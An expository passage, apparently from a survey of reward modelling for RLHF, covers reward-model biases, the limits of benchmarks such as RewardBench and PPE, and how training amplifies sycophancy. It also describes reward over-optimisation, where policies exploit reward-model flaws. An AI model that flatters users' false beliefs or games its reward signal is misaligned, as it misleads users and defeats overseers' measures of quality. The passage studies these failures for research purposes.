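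The visitors weren't the models' raters, though, and they saw pictures and answered a different question. One-word answers are also unlike the responses that reward models learn from. The search is good at finding strange biases, but an analyst would then have to test whether the models' own raters share them.

A later experiment separates the model's biases from the raters' without needing access to the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on the same choices with the same settings. The Llama version gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "friends". Both were trained on the same raters' choices, so at least one of them must misrepresent those raters'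 preferences. The original language models differed in the same way before they were trained on any preference data.

With about 77,000 choices, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking, while with around 100,000 it largely disappeared. But reward models built on Qwen, a third language model, still differed from both after 100,000 choices. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons relevant to love versus freedom, and where the choices provide little information, the model keeps its initial biases. Fitting two or three different language models to the same data is therefore a useful check that needs no new ratings, because wherever the results disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the raters.

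### Overvalued systems

A reward model can also favour the writing of a particular AI system. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward models with the Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. The difference between two systems' Elo ratings gives the expected share of votes for the first, $P$.

The reward models' average scores generally rose with the Arena ratings, but some systems scored far higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was a version of Gemma 2 9B tuned with a preference-based method called SimPO. Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch with GPT-4o mini as the opponent, dividing the error in the predicted win rate by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$. The mismatch for the Skywork reward model was 0.639. For example, if people would choose the Gemma system 40% of the time, the reward model would predict a 78% win rate.

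Most of the other overvalued systems had also been through preference tuning. This tuning may lead systems to write in ways that reward models overrate, which would make the error most likely on a newly trained policy's responses.

Their repair adds a constant to all of the overvalued system's scores, chosen so that the average predicted probability of winning equals $P$. They then relabel 20,000 pairs with the adjusted scores and retrain the reward model on them. This brought the predicted win rates closer to the Arena's, including for two systems not used in the repair. Unlike a majority vote, the adjustment reflects the degree of preference, but only on average. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 on maths and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, so a single constant can't correct both.

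The relabelling also changed preferences that nobody had measured in people. Before the relabelling, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the winning responses as in the losing ones. Afterwards, they appeared 0.6 times as often. Finding out whether Arena voters dislike emojis that much would require showing them pairs of responses that differ only in their emojis.

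## What current reward-model benchmarks measure

Most public benchmarks use a simpler test than any described so far. Each prompt has one response designated as right and one or more designated as wrong, and the result is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model gives the right response the highest score. What that percentage means depends on how the researchers decided which response was right, and in most cases they didn't ask raters which response they preferred.

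### Where the right answers come from

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used reward-model benchmark. It has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Many of the chat pairs came from earlier tests of language models, and the RewardBench team checked the labels by hand. Other pairs set a correct program against a buggy one, or test whether an assistant refuses when it should.

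The best reward models soon did so well that a harder test was needed. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, gave each of most of their 1,865 prompts one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. The leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. Each of the six domains has its own way of settling what is right:

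- For factuality, two language models judge each response separately, and a response gets a label only if they agree.
- For precise instructions, a program checks a requirement such as an emoji at the end of every sentence.
- For maths, a majority vote among generated answers suggests which is correct, and the researchers then check every item.
- For safety, GPT-4o applies written rules about when to refuse, and the researchers again check every item. They were deliberately cautious where users might disagree about what an assistant should do.
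- For focus, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question, because a language model had altered the prompt.
- The last domain, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

Ties is the only domain where the size of a score difference matters. Part of a model's result depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the right answers "red" and "violet" score 3.0 and 2.0, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 1.0, so the model passes this part. But nobody asked raters whether they like "red" and "violet" equally.

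RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses, and its wrong responses contain deliberately inserted errors. A reward model loses points if it prefers a polished answer with an error to a plain correct one. These pairs closely resemble the counterfactual pairs of the previous section, but RM-Bench specifies in advance which response a model should prefer. If raters prefer the polished answer with the error 60% of the time, a reward model that accurately predicts their preference fails the item.

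### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to cover the points and another to avoid them. Five people then scored the responses from 1 to 5. For coverage of the personal points, the responses written to cover them averaged at least 4.84 in every domain, and the others averaged at most 1.49. The researchers had faulty responses rewritten until a final checker approved them all. The users never chose between the two responses, so the label records only which one fits the list.

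Ma and colleagues intended the two responses to differ only in how well they suit the user, but their results make this doubtful. By default, the reward model gets no information about the user, so it should be right about half the time unless users tend to want the same things. The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72–76% of the time, depending on the domain. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal and general preferences. The wrong responses were also somewhat worse in general, as might be expected of answers written to avoid what the user wanted to know. On questions about society and culture, they averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the right ones.

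Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the starting level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. This is a useful test of whether a model can use information about a person. It would also test the fourth claim from the opening section, about a named population, if the users themselves judged the pairs.

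### The benchmarks compared

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. One is based on people's votes and the other on answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Source of the right answer | Left out | What it scores | Descriptive claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Earlier datasets, known bugs and refusals, checked by hand | Labels that failed the check | Accuracy on pairs | None directly |
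| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models and the researchers | Responses without a clear verdict | Best of four; score gaps for ties | None directly |
| RM-Bench | Inserted errors | Not applicable to votes, since it has none | Accuracy across styles | Reaction to changes, if people judged the same pairs |
| PPE, votes | One Chatbot Arena user per pair | Ties, harmful conversations, personal data | Accuracy and six measures over language models | Predicting choices, but only which side wins |
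| PPE, correctness | Programs and answer keys | Prompts that were nearly always or never answered correctly | Accuracy and best-of-32 selection | None |
| Personalized RewardBench | A list of points for each user | Responses that failed human review | Accuracy on pairs | A named person's preferences, if that person judged |

### Why a high score says little about raters

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same language models as judges on a paired version of RewardBench 2 and on PPE's votes. GPT-5-chat picked the designated response in 93.4% of the RewardBench 2 pairs, but the response that the rater preferred in only 66.6% of the PPE pairs. Its RewardBench 2 score shows that it is good at finding correct and relevant answers, but not how often it can predict a person's choice.

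On the invented 60% item, a factuality benchmark would fail a perfect model of the raters and pass a model that wrongly predicted that 95% of them choose the short answer. Items that test precise instructions have the same problem. A program always detects when one sentence in a long answer lacks an emoji, but a busy rater may miss it. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. It may be bad at checking instructions, or it may have learned from raters who didn't check them. RewardBench 2 can't distinguish these explanations because it contains no raters' choices on those items.

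Removing doubtful items makes the scores higher and less informative about raters. Suppose 95% of raters agree on half of the pairs and 55% agree on the other half. The best possible accuracy is 75% on all pairs and 95% on the clear half, so keeping only the clear half raises the ceiling although no model has improved. A model that always outputs 0.95 now looks perfect, because the pairs on which it would have been badly overconfident are gone. This filtering is sensible for a test of correctness, since a disputed label can't establish whether an answer is right.

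RewardBench 2 scores are still related to how well reward models predict votes. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, these scores correlated 0.89 with scores on PPE's votes. Among similar models of varying quality, the better ones tend to do better on both, but the strongest judges don't necessarily rank in the same order on both. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the paired version of RewardBench 2 (92.0% versus 90.1%) but considerably less accurate at predicting the votes of Arena users (62.7% versus 69.8%).

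### Predicting 16,038 votes

PPE's votes come much closer to testing a model of the raters. They are from Chatbot Arena, where each voter writes the prompt and can declare a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 comparisons so that 20 well-known language models appeared equally often, then removed personal data and harmful conversations, keeping 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages.

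The reward models in their 2024 table were right on 56.6–66.6% of votes, excluding ties. A rule that always picks the longer response was right on 59.8%, which beat five of the 13 reward models. The best language-model judges at the time reached 68.6% as a group, and the best judge in Lai and colleagues' later tests reached 69.8%. Such a small gain from much stronger models might mean that accuracy is close to its ceiling, or that general ability doesn't help much in predicting these people's votes. PPE has only one vote per pair, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

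PPE reports six other measures. The table shows all seven for the most and least accurate reward models and for the length rule.

| Measure | Athene-RM-70B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on votes | 66.6% | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Row-wise Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
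| Separability | 84.7% | 69.5% | 76.3% |
| Confidence agreement | 93.9% | 87.9% | 35.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Only accuracy concerns individual votes. For the other measures, Frick and colleagues use the reward model's scores to estimate how often each of the 20 language models would beat each of the others. The Spearman and Kendall correlations compare the ranking these win rates give with the ranking from real votes. The row-wise Pearson correlation compares the win rates themselves with those from real votes, one language model at a time.

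The last three measures concern confidence and come from Li, Chiang and colleagues' *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They rely on *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating each language model's score. Separability is the share of pairs of language models whose confidence intervals don't overlap. The length rule does well on this measure because separability doesn't depend on whether the order is right. Confidence agreement is an average over pairs of language models, where a pair scores 1 if the reward model and the votes both separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either doesn't separate them.

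The Brier score is the easiest to misread, because the earlier sections used that name for a score on individual judgments. Here it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{i,j\}}\Big(\hat P(f_i^* < f_j^*) - O_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where $f_i^*$ is the bootstrapped score of language model $i$, and $O_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ really ranks below $j$ and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the $N = 190$ pairs of language models. $\hat P$ is therefore the reward model's certainty that one assistant is worse than another overall, not its probability that a rater will choose one response.

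Suppose raters prefer one assistant's responses to another's 55% of the time. If a reward model scores the preferred assistant's response higher in 55% of 1,600 comparisons, the bootstrapped probability that this assistant is better would be above 0.999, and the reward model's Brier score for that pair of assistants would be almost zero. A reward model that scores the same assistant's response higher in 95% of comparisons would do equally well, although it overstates the raters' preference by 40 percentage points. On individual votes, a model with Athene's accuracy that always assigned a probability of 0.666 to the response it scored higher would have a Brier score of 0.22. Athene's published Brier score of 0.07 is not evidence that its probabilities are better than that model's.

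The Skywork model predicts individual votes worse than the length rule but ranks the assistants better than Athene does. This is possible because mistakes on single pairs can cancel in an average over hundreds of them. Similarly, in Jha's comparison, two groups of human raters often chose different winners but produced identical rankings of six language models. The rankings were identical partly because there were so few models. Jha calculated that the same disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

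### Benchmarks from 2026

Several newer benchmarks cover harder tasks, but they mostly keep the older approach to labels. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) evaluates recorded sequences of an AI agent's actions. A panel of three language models supplied the labels, and two people checked a sample. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.71–0.86, which is high. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has 1,331 pairs of legal answers, labelled with written scoring rules and verified by people. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other, and with the automatic labels, about 80% of the time.

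*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compares long research reports and keeps the close cases, which most benchmarks filter out. It excludes pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. But language models assign the scores, and people check the resulting labels. These people agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The discussion reduced disagreement, much as cleaning did in the follow-up to HelpSteer2.

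*OSReward* (2026) comes closest to collecting suitable data. Three people independently judge each recording of an agent using a computer, and experienced researchers settle any disagreement. The benchmark uses the final verdict, but the three original verdicts would be more useful for testing whether a reward model can identify which recordings people find hard to judge.

### Do the scores predict usefulness?

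Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that the benchmarks were never meant to describe raters. Frick and colleagues say that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether training on it produces a good language model. Running that training for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so developers want a test that predicts the result with less. Malik and colleagues chose verifiable answers over subjective preferences for this reason. On this view, we should judge a benchmark by how well its scores predict later performance.

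The best evidence for RewardBench 2 comes from selection among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one response per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the responses they picked. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and most of the seven tests have answers that can be checked. The result is therefore good evidence that RewardBench 2 identifies scoring functions that are useful for selecting responses, mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

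RewardBench 2 scores were less useful for predicting how well a trained policy would perform. In tests with 17 reward models and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, very low scores did predict poor policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy had started from the same language model. When they hadn't, performance dropped sharply, even if the reward model had a top score. Reward models trained on a different kind of prompt from those used in PPO also did badly. Malik and colleagues found the same problem with the other benchmarks they tried, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

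This finding limits any benchmark that gives each reward model a single number, because a reward model's usefulness depends partly on the policy. A descriptive test is still necessary, but even a perfect descriptive score might not be enough for a developer to choose which reward model to use.

Frick and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, PPE, predict how people rate models trained with a reward model. Nine reward models each picked better and worse responses to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of picks using DPO, which learns directly from such pairs. Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. A reward model's accuracy on the human votes already in PPE best predicted its trained model's rating, with an overall correlation of 0.77, while the Spearman and Kendall measures had almost no predictive value. Among these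 strong reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with lower ratings.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and prompt categories, so the best one probably looks better than it is. Still, the result gives developers some reason to care about predicting individual choices. Arena users supplied both the benchmark votes and the final ratings, so it is unsurprising that one predicts the other. If these users share a bias towards long answers, a reward model with that bias could do well on both.

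### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn played the part of the true human preferences, and the other nine were imperfect copies. For every combination, they measured how often the copy agreed with the "true" model on RewardBench's pairs. They then trained one policy on the copy and another on the true model, and calculated

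$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the copy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on the true model. A value of 0.7 means that training on the copy produced 70% of the available improvement. Wen and colleagues call the shortfall *policy regret*.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 when the reward model selected among finished responses and 0.61 with PPO. Copies with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly. Calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06, which makes sense because a scoring function only has to rank responses correctly.

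This is probably the strongest evidence for the defenders' position, because the property a model of the raters most needs did little to predict a good policy. But the experiment used a reward model as the "true preferences", and the copies' errors came from randomly flipped labels. The experiment therefore leaves out the raters' shared biases, where the two standards conflict most.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

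Lai and colleagues suspected that accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model chose a response for the right reason. They studied *generative reward models*, which write an explanation before choosing a response. In their example, a person says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is cold. A model might correctly choose the sympathetic response but give the list as its reason. Their rationale-based score counts a choice only if it is right and the explanation matches a reference explanation.

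The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising. Across the reward models tested, the policy's later performance had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with a rationale-based score.

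The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published results for the other six reward models give a correlation of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the rationale-based score. The rationale-based score still does better, and it was useful for identifying the one reward model that failed badly. But one unusual model out of seven isn't enough to establish that accuracy is generally a poor predictor.

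The rationale-based score mostly tests agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched them. This makes it a weak test of the second descriptive claim, that a reward model weighs features as the raters do. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini was told only which response had won and generated a reason for the choice. The HelpSteer3 references are better for testing this claim, because Gemini built them from several people's reviews. But a written explanation may not describe what determined the choice, as Hoffman found with human judges. Changing the list while keeping the sympathy would test the claim more directly.

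*Personalized RewardBench* shows how the choice of statistic can make a benchmark look more predictive. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores, then compared that ranking with how well the models performed when used to select among 16 responses and to train with PPO. NDCG was 0.92 for selection and 0.93 for PPO, but the Spearman correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37. NDCG gives most weight to the top of the list. Under one common formula, putting the best of six models first and shuffling the other five gives an average NDCG of 0.94.

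A random order of six models would reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain. That makes the six scores reliable, but the correlation is still estimated from only six models. Their benchmark did better than two earlier personalized datasets on every measure, so it may well be an improvement, but the evidence that it can rank reward models for later use is weak.

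### What a test of raters would need

Some of the missing measurements would take almost no extra work. PPE already has 16,038 human choices, so its maintainers could calculate log loss or a Brier score on each vote, using the probability implied by the difference between the two responses' scores. Many reward models' scores have no meaningful scale, so it would be fair to rescale each model's scores on some of the votes and test them on the rest. The ties could also be useful, because a model of the raters should usually give those pairs probabilities near 0.50.

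Estimating the best score a reward model could achieve requires new votes. If a second person judged 1,000 of PPE's pairs, the results would give the rate of agreement to within about 3 percentage points, and the best possible Brier score could be calculated from it. But the second person wouldn't have written the prompt and might care about different things from the person who did. Showing the same new pairs to several people from one population would avoid this problem and also give the preference probability for each pair.

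Rater identifiers matter for any claim about individuals. PPE averages fewer than three votes per person, too few to describe anyone. PRISM has identifiers but no shared items, so MultiPref, which has both, is the best existing starting point. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) already turns multiple judgments in MultiPref, HelpSteer3 and two other datasets into vote shares for training. A benchmark could hold out some of those shares and score predictions against them. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a small example to follow for collecting repeated judgments from the same people.

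Counterfactual pairs also exist, but there are few human judgments of them. RM-Bench varies style in a controlled way but has no human votes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues collected votes on only about 100 pairs per feature. Having five people judge 1,000 RM-Bench pairs would take 5,000 votes, less than a third of the number in PPE. Reward models could then be scored twice on the same pairs, once for choosing the correct response and once for predicting how many people choose the polished but incorrect one.

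## Using a model of raters as the target of training

A reward model that predicts new choices, gives the right probabilities, and shares the raters' biases would pass every test described so far. Training a policy on its scores could still produce a bad assistant, because the scores partly reflect the raters' mistakes. On the invented 60% item, for example, training would make the policy more likely to write the longer answer with the factual error.

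### How training enlarges a small bias

The best-studied case is sycophancy towards users who need correcting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features. A logistic regression on those features predicted the crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped a response win, and no single feature changed a response's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

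They also collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other explained the mistake. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the explanation, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

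Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. The gap was 10.6 points, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from raters' preferences.

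But a small gap in the data can have a large effect after training. Leaving out ties, raters in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a leaning. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with it. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, as in the earlier example of comforting responses, the ideal trained policy weights each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. Training then changes the share that agree by

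$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy on this prompt therefore increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's responses agree with the user, and raters prefer any agreeing response to any correcting one with probability 0.60. A perfect model of the raters then scores agreeing responses 0.405 higher than correcting ones.

| Policy | Share of responses that agree |
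|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% |
| Trained with $\lambda = 1$ | 27% |
| Trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 94% |
| Best of 16 responses | 97% |

Shapira and colleagues also show that, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when raters favour them in average log-odds. With a strong penalty, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. With a weak penalty, this comparison can give the wrong prediction. Suppose all correcting responses score 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and 5% score 2. Agreeing responses then average only 0.1, and training with a penalty strength of $\lambda = 1$ reduces their share from 20% to 11%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, training favours the rare high-scoring responses so heavily that the share of agreeing responses rises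 to 41%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Keeping the best of $n$ responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less common on the others. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy fell under best-of-$n$ selection while others rose during reinforcement learning.

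Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. Their experiment can't establish that, because no raters judged the 128 responses. The public reward models might reward agreement more than their raters would.

### Responses that no rater has judged

Real reward models also make mistakes that raters wouldn't, and a model can make them even if it predicts well on ordinary responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has some odd feature that raters dislike but that earns the highest score from the reward model. A test on 1,000 ordinary pairs of responses would include about two with the feature, so the mistake would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. But a program that kept the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would return one with the feature 63% of the time.

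Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising too hard against a reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the "gold" model, in place of human raters because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised responses against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ selection. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores continued to rise.

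Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's responses have moved from the starting policy's. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-$n$, the gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has disappeared by twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early.

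They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

In this experiment, a perfect model of the raters would have solved the problem, because the gold model's scores were the standard of success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Sycophancy comes at least partly from that difference, so a more faithful reward model wouldn't remove it.

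Dubois and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with real people's choices, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites evidence of it in methods that have no separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Aouad and colleagues also asked how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of data. In their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

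$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by just 25%. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score. A formula with $\ln M$ instead of its square root fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They have yet to test it with human preferences.

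Another approach is to change the reward model itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a few non-negative factors with uncertain weights, to make the model rely less on shortcuts such as length. They report much less over-optimisation, but the method cannot separate a network's shortcuts from biases that raters share.

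### Which choices were mistakes?

It would be better to learn what raters value and leave out their errors. But choices alone can't separate the two. Here are two explanations of the 60% item:

| What raters value, in log-odds | Their error | Log-odds of choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, by 1.0 | Length adds 1.4 | 0.4 |
| The longer answer, by 0.4 | None | 0.4 |

Both explanations predict that 60% of raters will choose the longer answer. The policy should learn to write the correct answer if the explanation in the top row is true, and the longer answer if the other is true.

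Observing more of a person's choices wouldn't be enough to separate their values from their biases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a *planner* $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, so even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't determine $R$ from behaviour alone.

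Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be:

- The person values nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

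Any explanation of a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the simplest ones contain little else. A sensible account of the person's values and biases needs more. Reversing the values in that account, and having the planner pursue the opposite of the reversed values, gives an almost equally simple explanation of the same behaviour.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, makes a similar argument with the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find a reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. Christiano considers even this version wide open. Better prediction doesn't solve it, because a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person. Doing better than the person requires a model of the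 person's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Even Goldberg's equations outperformed the clinicians they imitated because fitting them treated the clinicians' inconsistency as error.

Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. Ratings of AI responses cover a similar range. A rater's mistakes are fairly easy to define when the response is an arithmetic answer, and much harder to define when it is advice about whether to leave a marriage.

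### What could separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. An analyst can write such assumptions down. For example, assuming that length has no value in itself would rule out the second explanation of the 60% item. That assumption is false for some readers, who like a fuller answer even when it contains no new facts.

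Researchers can also ask raters what they want. If raters report caring much more about accuracy than length, the explanation based on error becomes more plausible. But these reports are also behaviour, and using them as evidence of what people want requires assuming that people are sincere and understand their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Wu's participants gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

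Giving raters more time or help, such as pointing out a factual error and letting them choose again, seems more promising. Sharma and colleagues call for methods that go beyond unaided, non-expert ratings. This approach assumes that better-informed judgments reveal more of what people value, which few raters would reject. The help has to be reliable, though, because a persuasive but wrong criticism could make the judgments worse.

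### Trusting suspicious choices less

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) builds an assumption about error into training by giving less weight to choices that look like the product of a cognitive bias. One of its examples is the Linda problem. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she is a bank teller. She can't be more likely to be both, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

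For each comparison, a language model estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The method turns this into a reliability $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and uses it in the usual formula:

$$\rho = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\rho\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets how much suspicion it takes to lower the reliability, and $k$ sets how sharply the reliability falls. Because $D$ depends on what the rater chose, a correct answer to the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight. Methods that discount every answer to a tricky question would lose the information in the correct ones.

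Suppose three raters with a reliability of 0.1 each choose the biased answer, and one rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses the correct answer. The loss is lowest when the correct answer scores about 1.7 higher, even though most raters chose the biased one. Using the same reliability for all raters could not produce this result, because changing it only stretches or shrinks the score differences.

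Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. Then they trained Mistral 7B using the resulting reward models and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

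| Biased choices for each unbiased choice | Fixed reliability | Varying reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, training with a fixed reliability almost eliminated unbiased answers, while the new method scored 25.2 points higher than the untrained model. In a similar test on a smaller dataset, the new method scored 49.2% and fixed reliability about 9–10%, but the test had only 21 questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

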